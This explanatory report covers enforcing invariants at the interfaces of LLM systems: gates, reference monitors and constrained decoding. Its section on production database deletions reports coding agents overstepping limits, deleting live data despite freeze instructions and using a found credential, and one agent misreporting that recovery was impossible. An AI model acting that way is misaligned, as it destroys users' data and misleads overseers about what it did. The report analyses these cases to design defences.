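# Enforcing invariants at the interfaces of AI systems while they run

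## What it means to enforce an invariant at an AI interface

In computing, an invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of a system's operation. An invariant for a bank's software might be that no transfer creates or destroys money, and one for a lift controller might be that the lift never moves with its doors open. Programmers have been stating such conditions, and proving or testing them, since the 1960s. More recently, they have applied the practice to programs that call large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on text that reply to the text they receive. Many of these programs send emails, change databases or pay out money based on the reply.

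A model only returns output. The program around it supplies the input text, reads the output and carries out any action. The output sometimes includes a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to run a function, such as sending an email. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. An interface is a point where data or requests pass between the model and the program, a user or a tool. Enforcing an invariant at an interface means placing a component there, called a gate, that checks each request before it takes effect and blocks any that would break the invariant.

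For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that can issue refunds. The model reads a customer's message and the order record, and may then request a refund of some amount on an order. Whatever happens in the conversation, the total refunded on an order must never exceed the price paid. If p is the price paid and r is the total refunded so far, the invariant is r ≤ p.

"Never" is meant literally. In *AI Invariants Part 1*, a post for the security firm Securosis, Chris and Rich (2026) say that an invariant has no exceptions, so anything that seems to need one has to fit inside the rule. If the shop sometimes adds a goodwill payment on top of a full refund, then r ≤ p is not its policy. It would have to pay goodwill by a separate route with its own limit, or write the allowance into the condition.

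### From program proofs to contracts

The notation for such conditions dates from 1969, when Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* proposed rules for proving that a program does what its author intends. A precondition P is a statement that must be true before a piece of code C runs, and a postcondition Q is one that must be true of the result. In today's usual notation, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. Code that hangs forever therefore satisfies any postcondition.

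Two of Hoare's rules are enough to work out what the refund gate should test. Under his axiom of assignment, for a statement to hold after a variable is given a new value, the same statement with the new value substituted for the variable must hold beforehand. Paying a refund of amount a changes r to r + a. So for r ≤ p to hold after the payment, r + a ≤ p must hold before it, which makes r + a ≤ p the precondition of the refund function.

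The rule of iteration is that if a statement is true before a loop starts and each pass keeps it true, it will be true after any number of passes. An agent is a loop, so the rule applies to it. On a new order r is zero, so the invariant holds at the start, and if the program pays only after testing r + a ≤ p, the invariant holds after any number of requests. The method is attractive because this argument holds whatever requests the model makes, as long as the test is correct. If a programmer instead compares each amount with the price, a ≤ p, the program will allow two refunds of $60 on an $80 order and pay out $120.

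Design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer described in *Applying "Design by Contract"* in 1992, extends these ideas to the organisation of whole programs. In Meyer's example of a Paris courier, the precondition is that the client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs. The postcondition is that the courier delivers it within four hours. A broken precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the called code. Meyer adds a condition on data, the class invariant, which must be true of an object from its creation and which every public function must preserve. For an order record, r ≤ p is a class invariant.

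Meyer argued against extra checks because programmers who test everything "just in case" add code that can itself go wrong. Instead, he assigned each condition to one side of the contract and told programmers not to test it again on the other side. In his scheme, checking conditions while the program runs was mainly a debugging aid that developers could switch off.

That division of labour works because someone can find the faulty routine and repair it. Hoare made the stronger assumption that a program's text determines all its properties, so deduction can in principle discover them. Neither assumption holds when C is a model call. Code does not determine a model's behaviour, which varies from run to run, and the input can steer it. The input may contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the model reads, which it may follow as if they came from the user. Weng, Wang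 and colleagues (2026) write in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a study of open-source agents, that the postcondition of such a call never holds by construction, only where the program checks it. Even if the shop ran ten thousand test conversations without an excessive refund, {P} C {Q} would remain unproven. If the program tests r + a ≤ p and stops when the test fails, the condition is true of every request that passes.

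Meyer separated assertions, whose failure always reveals a bug, from awkward but expected cases, which a programmer handles with an ordinary "if" and a branch for each outcome. An excessive refund request from a model is one of the expected cases, so the test stays on in the live system, and somebody has to decide in advance what happens when it fails. In Meyer's scheme the caller guarantees the precondition, but here the model picks the order and the amount, and the shop cannot force it to meet the precondition. The refund function, or a gate in front of it, therefore has to do the testing.

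### Where a gate sits and how it can respond

The shop's program can run checks at three points. Before sending input to the model, it can confirm that the customer has logged in and that the order belongs to that customer, and it can leave other people's records out of the text. When the model replies, the program can test the output before anyone uses it, for example by checking whether the amount is a number or whether the wording promises a payment that nobody has made. When the model requests a tool, the program can test whether r + a ≤ p.

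A tool call usually arrives inside a reply, so the boundary between the two depends partly on what the program does next. A sentence promising $95 misleads a customer but doesn't move money, as a tool call for $95 does. The refund invariant is about money, so its check belongs at the tool. Screening customers' messages for manipulation may well reduce bad requests, but it cannot guarantee that r ≤ p.

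Chris and Rich reach a similar conclusion about where to enforce an invariant. They choose the harness, their term for the ordinary software that formats the prompt, calls the model, handles its tool calls and returns the response. They argue that the harness can enforce an invariant because it is deterministic, and that the model cannot. They also rule out classifiers, the smaller models that scan prompts and replies for forbidden content. This seems right for refunds, though randomness is not quite the reason. Even a classifier that always gave the same verdict on the same text would misjudge some texts, and nobody could list them beforehand. The refund check only compares three numbers, so it avoids this problem. But many rules, such as the rule that an assistant should not insult people, have no arithmetic test, and for those a classifier with a measured error rate may be the best gate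 available.

Suppose the model requests $95 on the $80 order, with nothing refunded so far. A gate has four possible responses:

- Allow: pass the request on unchanged, which here would break the rule.
- Block: refuse it and, in most designs, tell the model why, so that it can try again or explain the refusal to the customer.
- Rewrite: change the request into one that complies, such as a refund of $80.
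- Escalate: hold the request until a person decides.

Blocking and rewriting have precise counterparts in the theory of program security. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed mechanisms that examine a program's actions one by one and may end the program, suppress an action or insert a new one. Rewriting needs the most care, although it looks like the most helpful response. Cutting a $95 refund to $80 satisfies the invariant, but if the model had confused two orders, the correct refund might be nothing. If escalation lets a person approve the $95, then r ≤ p is no longer an invariant, and the shop's real rule is "no refund above the price without a manager's approval".

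All four responses come before the effect, whereas monitoring reports a violation and leaves it in place. A nightly list of over-refunded orders is monitoring. The list is useful because it can expose a flaw in the gate, but by then the money has gone. The research literature sometimes uses "monitor" for what this report calls a gate. The "program monitors" in Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), for example, intercept an action as the program attempts it. The paper also proves which kinds of rule such mechanisms can enforce, a result that is relevant to the tool checks of an airline agent.

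### Three strengths of a rule

The shop can write its refund rule in three ways, which differ in what it takes to break the rule. This classification comes from Weng and colleagues.

With a prompt-only rule, the shop puts "Never refund more than the customer paid" into the instructions for every conversation, but no code checks the outcome. This doesn't guarantee that refunds stay within the limit, because the model can make a mistake, or a customer's message or an injected instruction can lead it to break the rule. Including the rule is still sensible, since the model will then send fewer requests that are bound to fail and give customers better explanations.

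With a code-checked rule, the program tests each value and rejects or repairs any that violates the rule. The refund function computes r + a and compares it with p. An injected instruction can change what the model requests but cannot affect the comparison, so according to Weng and colleagues, the rule fails only if the check has a bug.

Such bugs are easy to write, even in one line. If the function accepts negative amounts, a "refund" of −$50 passes the test and lowers r to −$50, after which a refund of $130 on the $80 order passes too. The function must also require a > 0. Timing can also cause errors. Meyer points out that when several processors share data, one caller may find a condition true, and another may make it false before the first one acts. If two conversations about the same order each request $60 at the same moment, both checks may read r = 0 and both payments may go out.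 The program has to carry out the test and the payment as one indivisible step.

A capability-bound rule is one that the system lacks the means to break. The shop could replace the refund function that takes an amount with one that takes only an order number and pays back whatever remains of the price. The model then cannot specify an amount. Weng and colleagues say that a rule of this strength does not fail at all, which is true of the component that lacks the capability. The shop as a whole must still calculate the remaining balance correctly and make sure that no other function can send money. The assistant also can no longer give partial refunds, such as the $20 a customer might deserve for a late parcel.

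### Soundness and transparency

Stopping violations is one of two things a gate should do. Researchers in *runtime enforcement*, the field that studies such mechanisms, judge them by two criteria. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) states these compactly under the name "effective enforcement". Let σ be the sequence of requests that a system makes and G(σ) the sequence that gets past the gate.

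- Soundness: G(σ) obeys the rule, for every σ.
- Transparency: if σ already obeys the rule, then G(σ) ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ means "equivalent to", and the designer chooses what counts as equivalent. The strictest choice is to require an identical sequence of actions, which still allows a gate to delay a request until it has confirmed that everything so far is valid.

A gate that refuses every refund is sound, because the total refunded stays at zero and so never exceeds the price. But it is useless, since the shop could have had the same protection by not building the assistant. A gate that grants every request is transparent but provides no protection. The table compares four gates on an $80 order. In one conversation, the model makes legitimate requests for $30 and then $40. In another, it requests $60 twice. All amounts are positive.

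| Gate | Paid after $30, then $40 | Paid after $60, then $60 | Sound | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | $0 | $0 | yes | no |
| Grants everything | $70 | $120 | no | yes |
| Tests a ≤ p | $70 | $120 | no | yes |
| Tests r + a ≤ p | $70 | $60 | yes | yes |

*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes a less extreme version of the useless gate. Its enforcer corrects a faulty system by suppressing the bad behaviour, but it also suppresses inputs on most of the ports of a second system that already complied. The enforcer is sound, so the paper adds transparency to its definition of enforcement to exclude it. The refund function that can only pay the full remaining balance has the same defect, because it prevents partial refunds that the assistant could make before.

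Transparency as defined above protects only systems that comply throughout, so it places no limit on how a gate treats a system after one violation. Suppose the shop's gate blocks the second $60 request and then locks the order permanently. The customer is still entitled to up to $20 and cannot get it, but the gate passes both tests because it has altered no compliant sequence. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) addresses this with a stricter criterion called eventual transparency, which requires the gate to stop interfering once the system's remaining behaviour complies with the rule. This matters for agents because a model that receives a refusal will often correct itself on the next attempt.

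Soundness and transparency are both relative to the rule as written. A $40 refund to someone who lies about a broken kettle still satisfies r ≤ p, so a sound and transparent gate will let it through.

### Failing closed and failing open

The definitions so far assume that the gate reaches a verdict, but the order database may not respond, or the model may return an amount that the program cannot parse. A gate that refuses the request in such cases fails closed, and one that lets it through fails open. Failing closed keeps the gate sound but delays some legitimate refunds. Failing open avoids this delay but gives up the guarantee for as long as the fault lasts, so an attacker who can cause the fault can choose when the guarantee is absent.

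Whether a check fails open or closed is often an accident of how someone wrote a conditional. Weng and colleagues reproduce a check from STORM, an open-source research system. The program asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No." It rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no" or declines to answer. The same code fails closed if the check raises an error, telling the user that the input is inappropriate, so its author evidently considered crashes but overlooked unexpected answers.

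The remedy is "fail-safe defaults", a design principle from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) that bases access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Under this principle, STORM's program would approve a topic only on reading "Yes." and reject everything else. The shop's program would pay only after it had read r, p and a and found that the inequality holds. Refusal is a good default for refunds because a late refund does little harm. Where doing nothing is dangerous, a system needs a fallback, a known safe behaviour to switch to when a check fails.

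### The reference monitor

A correct check does no good if requests can go around it. The standard account of what else a gate needs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumes that a malicious user has a legitimate account and can run any program he likes. It proposes a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements the monitor must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete.

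Like Anderson's malicious user, an assistant influenced by an injected instruction has legitimate access and will try things the designers did not foresee.

The requirement that the mechanism always run, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, is the easiest to break as a system grows. If the shop later gives its assistant a function for issuing store credit or running database queries, calls to that function won't pass through the refund check. Anderson found a similar gap in a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. A user could therefore get around the confinement by going through the operating system.

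An assistant that can also edit order records can defeat the gate without changing its code. It can raise p from $80 to $500 and then request $500. The inequality still holds, so the gate approves the request and the shop loses $420. The gate's settings and any data it relies on need the same protection as its code.

The GCOS III operating system as a whole was too large to serve as the reference monitor. Anderson reports that it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too many to examine completely. The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. The panel did not consider testing by attack a substitute. If hired intruders break in, they have found a flaw, but if they fail, the state of the system's security is still unknown. The same is true after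 a long run of test conversations in which a model happens to obey its prompt. Meyer's complaint about piled-up checks also applies here, because every rule added to a gate makes the gate harder to verify. The refund gate reads two numbers from the order record, compares them with the request, pays and updates the total, so a careful reviewer could check it in an afternoon.

Anderson also stated that the reference monitor presupposes that the system has correctly identified each user, that the hardware works and that communications are protected. The refund gate relies on the same assumptions. Someone with a stolen password can ask the assistant to refund a genuine order in full, to a new card if the refund function permits it, and the refund will still satisfy r ≤ p.

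## Production databases deleted by coding agents

The refund assistant has one dangerous function, and a single comparison guards it. A coding agent writes and runs programs, usually through a command line, so it can attempt almost anything allowed by the computer and the passwords it can access. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database, which holds the live data of a running service. Both users had given written rules against unapproved or destructive changes, but no check stopped either deletion.

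### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets users describe an app in ordinary language and has an agent write and run it, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days that July building an app this way. He had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) describes a message in which the agent stated the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings about the freeze, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) places Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings beside a different complaint, that the agent had invented thousands of records.

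On 18 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had not realised that testing and the live app shared one database, which gave the agent's development sessions direct access to the live data.

When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes.

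Most of these details come from Lemkin, who did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack also noted. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the main point in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, deserves less weight because a model generated it when asked for a reason, and it may have little to do with what caused the command.

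Lemkin wanted two invariants. The first was that nothing changes during a freeze without his permission. The second was that the agent never deletes live records, even when no freeze is in effect. If D is the set of live records before an action by the agent and D′ is the set after it, the second invariant is D ⊆ D′. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the prompt, and as far as Lemkin's published posts show, the live records had no other protection.

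Enforcing the freeze in code would require a switch that the user can operate but the agent cannot. Before each change to the code or the database, Replit's program would check the switch and, if the freeze was on, refuse any change the user had not approved.

It is hard for a gate to recognise which commands will change a database. According to the agent's messages, the command that destroyed the data was "npm run db:push". This tells npm, a common programming tool, to run whatever script the project has stored under the name "db:push". A gate that searched commands for words like "delete" would have missed it. A gate at the database can recognise a deletion more easily, because it has to arrive there as an explicit instruction to delete something.

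Even at the database, a check for D ⊆ D′ would have been difficult because the test and live tables were in the same database. An agent building an app routinely creates and deletes test tables, so a gate that blocked every deletion would have protected the executives' records but made ordinary development impossible. To allow test deletions safely, the gate would have needed a reliable way to tell live records from test ones, which the setup did not provide.

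### Separating development from production

Replit's main remedy, a capability limit, was to give each app two separate databases. Masad wrote that automatic separation would "prevent this categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the feature while it was still in beta.

According to Replit's current documentation, an app finds its database through a variable called DATABASE_URL, which contains the database's address and password. The variable points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. If the agent ran the same command today, or a more destructive one, it would reach only test data, whatever led the model to issue it. The gate therefore no longer has to classify commands.

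In most apps, the agent can still view live data through a read replica, a regularly updated copy that accepts no changes. This seems a good compromise, because an agent investigating a fault needs to see the data far more often than change it. The user can edit live records by hand after turning on editing.

The agent's work can still affect live data by one route, which Replit kept by design because apps need new columns and tables as they grow. If the agent removes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to production when the user publishes the app. The publishing process first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy of production, and waits for approval. This escalates the decision to a person, so the protection depends on how carefully that person reads the question. Replit warns, for example, that a user who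 has renamed a table must confirm the rename when asked, or publishing will drop the data.

The limit also depends on where passwords end up. Users can connect an app to an outside database and store its password with the app's other secrets, but Replit's separation does not extend to that database. Replit also tells users not to paste production connection details into a chat. In an older version of the system, a copied app kept the original's DATABASE_URL, so both apps and their published versions used one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

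None of this enforces the freeze. On 20 July 2025, Lemkin wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit. He said the agent had broken his again seconds after he posted this. Masad promised a planning mode in which a user can talk to the agent without risk to the code. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The doubt is reasonable, since a freeze has to hold in the sessions where the agent can make changes, and a separate mode doesn't change those sessions.

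Replit also improved database recovery. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now restore a production database to an earlier point within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. This limits the damage when D ⊆ D′ is violated, but does not ensure that it holds at every step.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used to test changes before they go live. The agent encountered a credential mismatch. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then looked for an API token, which programs use like a password. It found one in an unrelated file,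 which PocketOS had created to manage its web domains. The agent used the token to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and deleted the storage volume containing the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

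The invariant was again D ⊆ D′, this time for an agent assigned to staging, and again it existed only as a prompt. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without a request from the user. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. A human colleague would probably have seen that the rule applied even more to a live database, but a prompt-only rule leaves that inference to the model.

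Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was valid and that the API treated the request like one from any automated script. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, its website for human users, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. Deletion through the API was immediate. A Railway employee had publicly told another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard, in a thread on the company's support site titled *Postgress volume lost*.

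The accounts differ over the backups. Crane wrote, before the data was recovered, that the backups had been deleted with the volume because Railway stored them inside it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The recovery supports Railway's claim that the data still existed, but it took three days, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it was possible.

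Crane also complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He conceded that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. Both may be right, because the narrower tokens reach less of an account, but Abdelwahab does not say that they permit fewer kinds of operation. A token for managing the live service's domains presumably has to reach production, and if it could do anything there, limiting it to that environment would not have saved the database.

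Two capability limits fit this case. The token could be restricted to changing domains, and production tokens could be kept off any machine where an agent can read files. PocketOS had given its agent a staging task, but the agent could read the file containing the token, so only the assignment kept it to staging. Replit's design works because the agent's session receives a different password from the production one. Separate databases would have offered much less protection if the agent could still have read the production password.

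Cursor or Railway could have run a check in code before the deletion. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails can stop commands that might destroy production environments, but they did not stop this one. A check in Cursor has to work out what a command will do on someone else's system. Railway was better placed, because its API received an explicit request to delete a particular volume and could have looked up whether a live service was using it.

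Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not achieve this, because an agent can send a name as easily as an identification number. A text message to the owner would work if the agent cannot read the owner's messages. But companies also run scripts that delete volumes overnight with nobody present, and a mandatory confirmation would stop all of them.

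Railway chose a delay instead. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the API now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, as the dashboard does. The gate rewrites a request to destroy data as a request to destroy it in two days unless someone objects. Scripts can continue without waiting for a person to answer, but the invariant is weaker. An agent can still take a live database out of service, and the data is only guaranteed to stay recoverable for 48 hours. That would have been enough time for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less if a firm lost a rarely used archive and noticed a week later.

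### Complete mediation in practice

Railway already had the right safeguard, a delay on deletions made in the dashboard, but the agent's request did not pass through it. Complete mediation failed because two routes led to the same deletion and the company had guarded only one. The delay therefore could not guarantee the volume's safety, even though it was sound for deletions made in the dashboard.

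The same limit applies to one of the remedies Abdelwahab recommends, Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The server gives agents a fixed list of operations and short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. His conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is true at most of requests that go through the server. An agent that can also run commands, and that finds an old token in a file, can call the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did.

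Putting the check in the operation itself closes such gaps. If the code that destroys a volume imposes the delay, the delay applies to the dashboard, the API and any interface that Railway adds later. However, that code receives a token and a volume number, which don't show that the agent's task concerned staging or that nobody had asked for a deletion. A check closer to the agent can use that information but covers fewer of the agent's actions. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) concluded, partly from measurements and partly from analysis, that no single control gave both broad coverage of an agent's actions and insight into what they meant.

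The same problem arises at the boundaries of test environments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached real companies' systems.

It therefore makes sense for a team that gives an agent a command line to list every credential that can delete its data and every place where the agent could find one. The list has to record what the hosting company lets each credential do, which may be far more than its owner intended. PocketOS would have listed its token under web domains if it had recorded only the intended use.

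## Structured outputs and the form of a reply

The refund gate can compare r + a with p only if it can find a, the amount, in the model's reply. Ordinary code can't reliably extract the amount from a sentence like "I've sent you $45, less the postage". Programs therefore tend to request replies in JSON, a text format that labels each value, as in {"order": "A17", "amount": 45}. A schema lists the expected fields and what each may contain. The invariant is that every reply fits the schema.

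A program can seek a particular reply format in three ways, from weakest to strongest. It can ask for the format in the prompt, test each reply and ask again when the test fails, or use a service that prevents the model from writing anything else. Such a service uses constrained decoding, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer under the name "structured outputs".

### From schema to mask

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few characters. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder draws one. Without constraints, the decoder can draw a curly bracket where it would make the JSON invalid.

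*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to prevent malformed output. A parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next, and the decoder chooses only among those. The method needs the model's full list of probabilities at every step. Customers of companies such as OpenAI could not add the method themselves because they were not given that list.

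OpenAI built it into its own service in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the steps:

1. The developer sends a schema with the request.
2. The service converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. It stores the result, so only the first request with a new schema is slow. At launch this took under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one.
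3. Before each new token, the service uses the grammar and the text so far, which together give a state s, to find A(s), the set of tokens allowed next.
4. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and draws from the rest.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the decoder draws from

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summing over all u in A(s),

when t is in A(s), and p′(t) = 0 when it is not. Suppose the reply has reached {"order": "A17", "amount": and the schema requires a number. The model gives 0.5 to "45", 0.2 to "95" and 0.3 to a quotation mark, which would begin a value in words. The quotation mark is not in A(s), so the decoder divides the other two by 0.7, and "45" rises to 0.71 and "95" to 0.29. The reply will now contain a number, but the mask has added no information about which number is right.

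A token belongs to A(s) if at least one valid reply could still follow it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the decoder as masking tokens that will provably lead outside the grammar. This is difficult partly because a model's tokens do not match the grammar's symbols one to one. A single token may contain both an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it, so the software has to work out which combinations the vocabulary allows.

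OpenAI chose a context-free grammar over a finite-state machine, which is simpler but doesn't record how many brackets are open. A finite-state machine can handle a flat refund request but may fail to match the brackets in deeply nested data.

### Checking afterwards and trying again

Before the launch, developers relied on prompts, open-source tools and repeated requests. OpenAI had offered a "JSON mode" since the previous year, but this only ensured that a reply was valid JSON. The reply could still lack the amount field.

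In OpenAI's test of complex schemas, replies from the older model gpt-4-0613 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Training a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to follow schemas raised this to 93%, and adding the mask raised it to 100%. A correctly built mask guarantees a match for any reply that finishes.

Retrying can also get close to 100% with a good model. If each attempt succeeded independently 93% of the time, three attempts would all fail about once in 2,900 requests. With a 40% success rate, all three would fail more than a fifth of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model that gets a schema wrong once will probably get it wrong again. No number of attempts guarantees success, so the program still needs a safe response for when they all fail.

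The mask can enforce only what a grammar expresses, but a check on a finished reply can run any code, so it can look up the order and test whether r + a ≤ p. Most programs that pay out money will need both.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking and retrying both end in a valid reply, but they make different replies more likely. Suppose the shop's schema allows two decisions, "refund in full" and "escalate". The model begins with "refund" with probability 0.6 and with "escalate" with probability 0.4. After "refund", it continues with "in full" only a tenth of the time. It usually gives a partial amount instead, such as $20, which the schema does not allow. After "escalate", it always ends validly.

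Out of 100 unconstrained replies, 6 are full refunds, 40 are escalations and 54 are invalid. A program that discards invalid replies and tries again will produce full refunds in 6 out of 46 cases, or 13%. Either first token can lead to a valid reply, so a mask leaves both probabilities unchanged. Once the decoder has drawn "refund", the mask permits only the ending "in full".

| Method | Refund in full | Escalate | Invalid |
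|---|---|---|---|
| One unconstrained attempt | 6% | 40% | 54% |
| Retry until valid | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Mask at each step | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The shop would pay full refunds ten times as often as the model would have proposed them without the mask, and every reply would pass validation.

Park, Wang and colleagues (*Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, 2024) showed this effect and stated the correct rule. Let c(t) be the probability that the model would produce a valid reply if it continued from token t without constraints. The decoder should draw t in proportion to p(t) × c(t). This gives "refund" a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "escalate" a weight of 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4, or probabilities of 13% and 87%. Masking in effect replaces c(t) with 1 whenever it is above zero.

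Park and colleagues also produced the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and it did so about 90% of the time. Then they imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. The decoder still chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000. Only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

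An exact correction is impractical because c(t) depends on everything the model might write next. Park and colleagues' ASAp algorithm estimates this correction from repeated samples and approaches the true distribution. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. After an invalid token, plain masking goes back one token and ASAp returns to the start. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) offers a compromise that usually returns to a recent point where the model was uncertain. *TreeCoder* (2025) lists two other methods that reach the true distribution in the limit, one of which runs well in parallel but uses more memory.

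The distortion is small when the model would nearly always fit the schema without masking. If a valid ending followed "refund" with probability 0.95 instead of 0.1, true conditioning would give 59% and masking 60%. This is a good reason to train models on schemas, as OpenAI did, and to describe the format in the prompt, as Anthropic's service does automatically. The shop could also add "partial refund" to the permitted decisions, which would give the 54 invalid replies a valid form.

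### Whether constraints make answers worse

Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether requiring a format lowers the quality of answers. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) reran three reasoning tasks from that debate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four open-source constraint engines. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them. On a task of joining the last letters of names, it rose from 50.7% to between 51.2% and 54.0%. No engine scored below the unconstrained model on any task, but most of the gains were small and all came from one model.

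*The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. Most open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, lost accuracy when producing structured output, while recent closed models lost almost none. The open models lost accuracy with or without a mask, so part of the loss comes from asking a model to reason and format at once. Very small models may lose the most accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the schema can be a material part of the problem, and warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema".

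By contrast, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports a proof that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. In its experiments, masking matched or beat free generation, with gains of up to 17.4%. These papers partly answer different questions. The loss reported in *The Format Tax* matters to a developer deciding whether to ask for JSON at all, but a developer whose program needs JSON will have that loss with or without a mask.

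Masking can distort a model's choices without lowering its accuracy, as the refund example shows. Suppose the decoder draws from the model's full list and redraws only when a token falls outside A(s). This gives exactly p′(t) and changes only the replies that would have been invalid. If those count as wrong anyway, accuracy cannot fall. When "escalate" is the right answer, one free attempt and one masked attempt each produce it 40% of the time. Retrying produces it 87% of the time, so masking can still be the worse choice.

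It is also questionable to count invalid and wrong replies as equally bad when a program acts on them. The shop can easily catch an invalid reply and try again. With the mask, the same 54 replies become full refunds that look like any others. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000" where the correct form is "89000". The mask blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000".

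Letting the model reason before the format constraint applies seems to recover much of the lost accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, free reasoning followed by structured output recovered most of it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that doing both steps in one reply takes only 5 to 20 extra tokens, though a constraint that starts too early can cut the reasoning short.

Providers now support reasoning before the answer in different ways. In 2024, OpenAI suggested a schema with a field for reasoning steps before the answer. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the grammar does not apply to the model's separate thinking text. Anthropic also warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field may trigger a refusal. Its service writes required fields before optional ones, so if a developer makes the answer required and the explanation optional, the model has to answer before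 it explains.

### What providers offer in 2026

Anthropic released structured outputs as a public beta for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and now offers them as a standard feature on newer models. Like OpenAI, it applies them to both ordinary replies and tool calls. Neither company supports all of JSON Schema, and the differences matter for a refund field. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*.

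| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for a number | yes, except on fine-tuned models | no |
| Minimum and maximum length of a list | yes, except on fine-tuned models | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Structures that contain themselves | yes | no |
| Optional fields | no, but a field may be null | up to 24 per request |
| Response to an unsupported feature | error | error |

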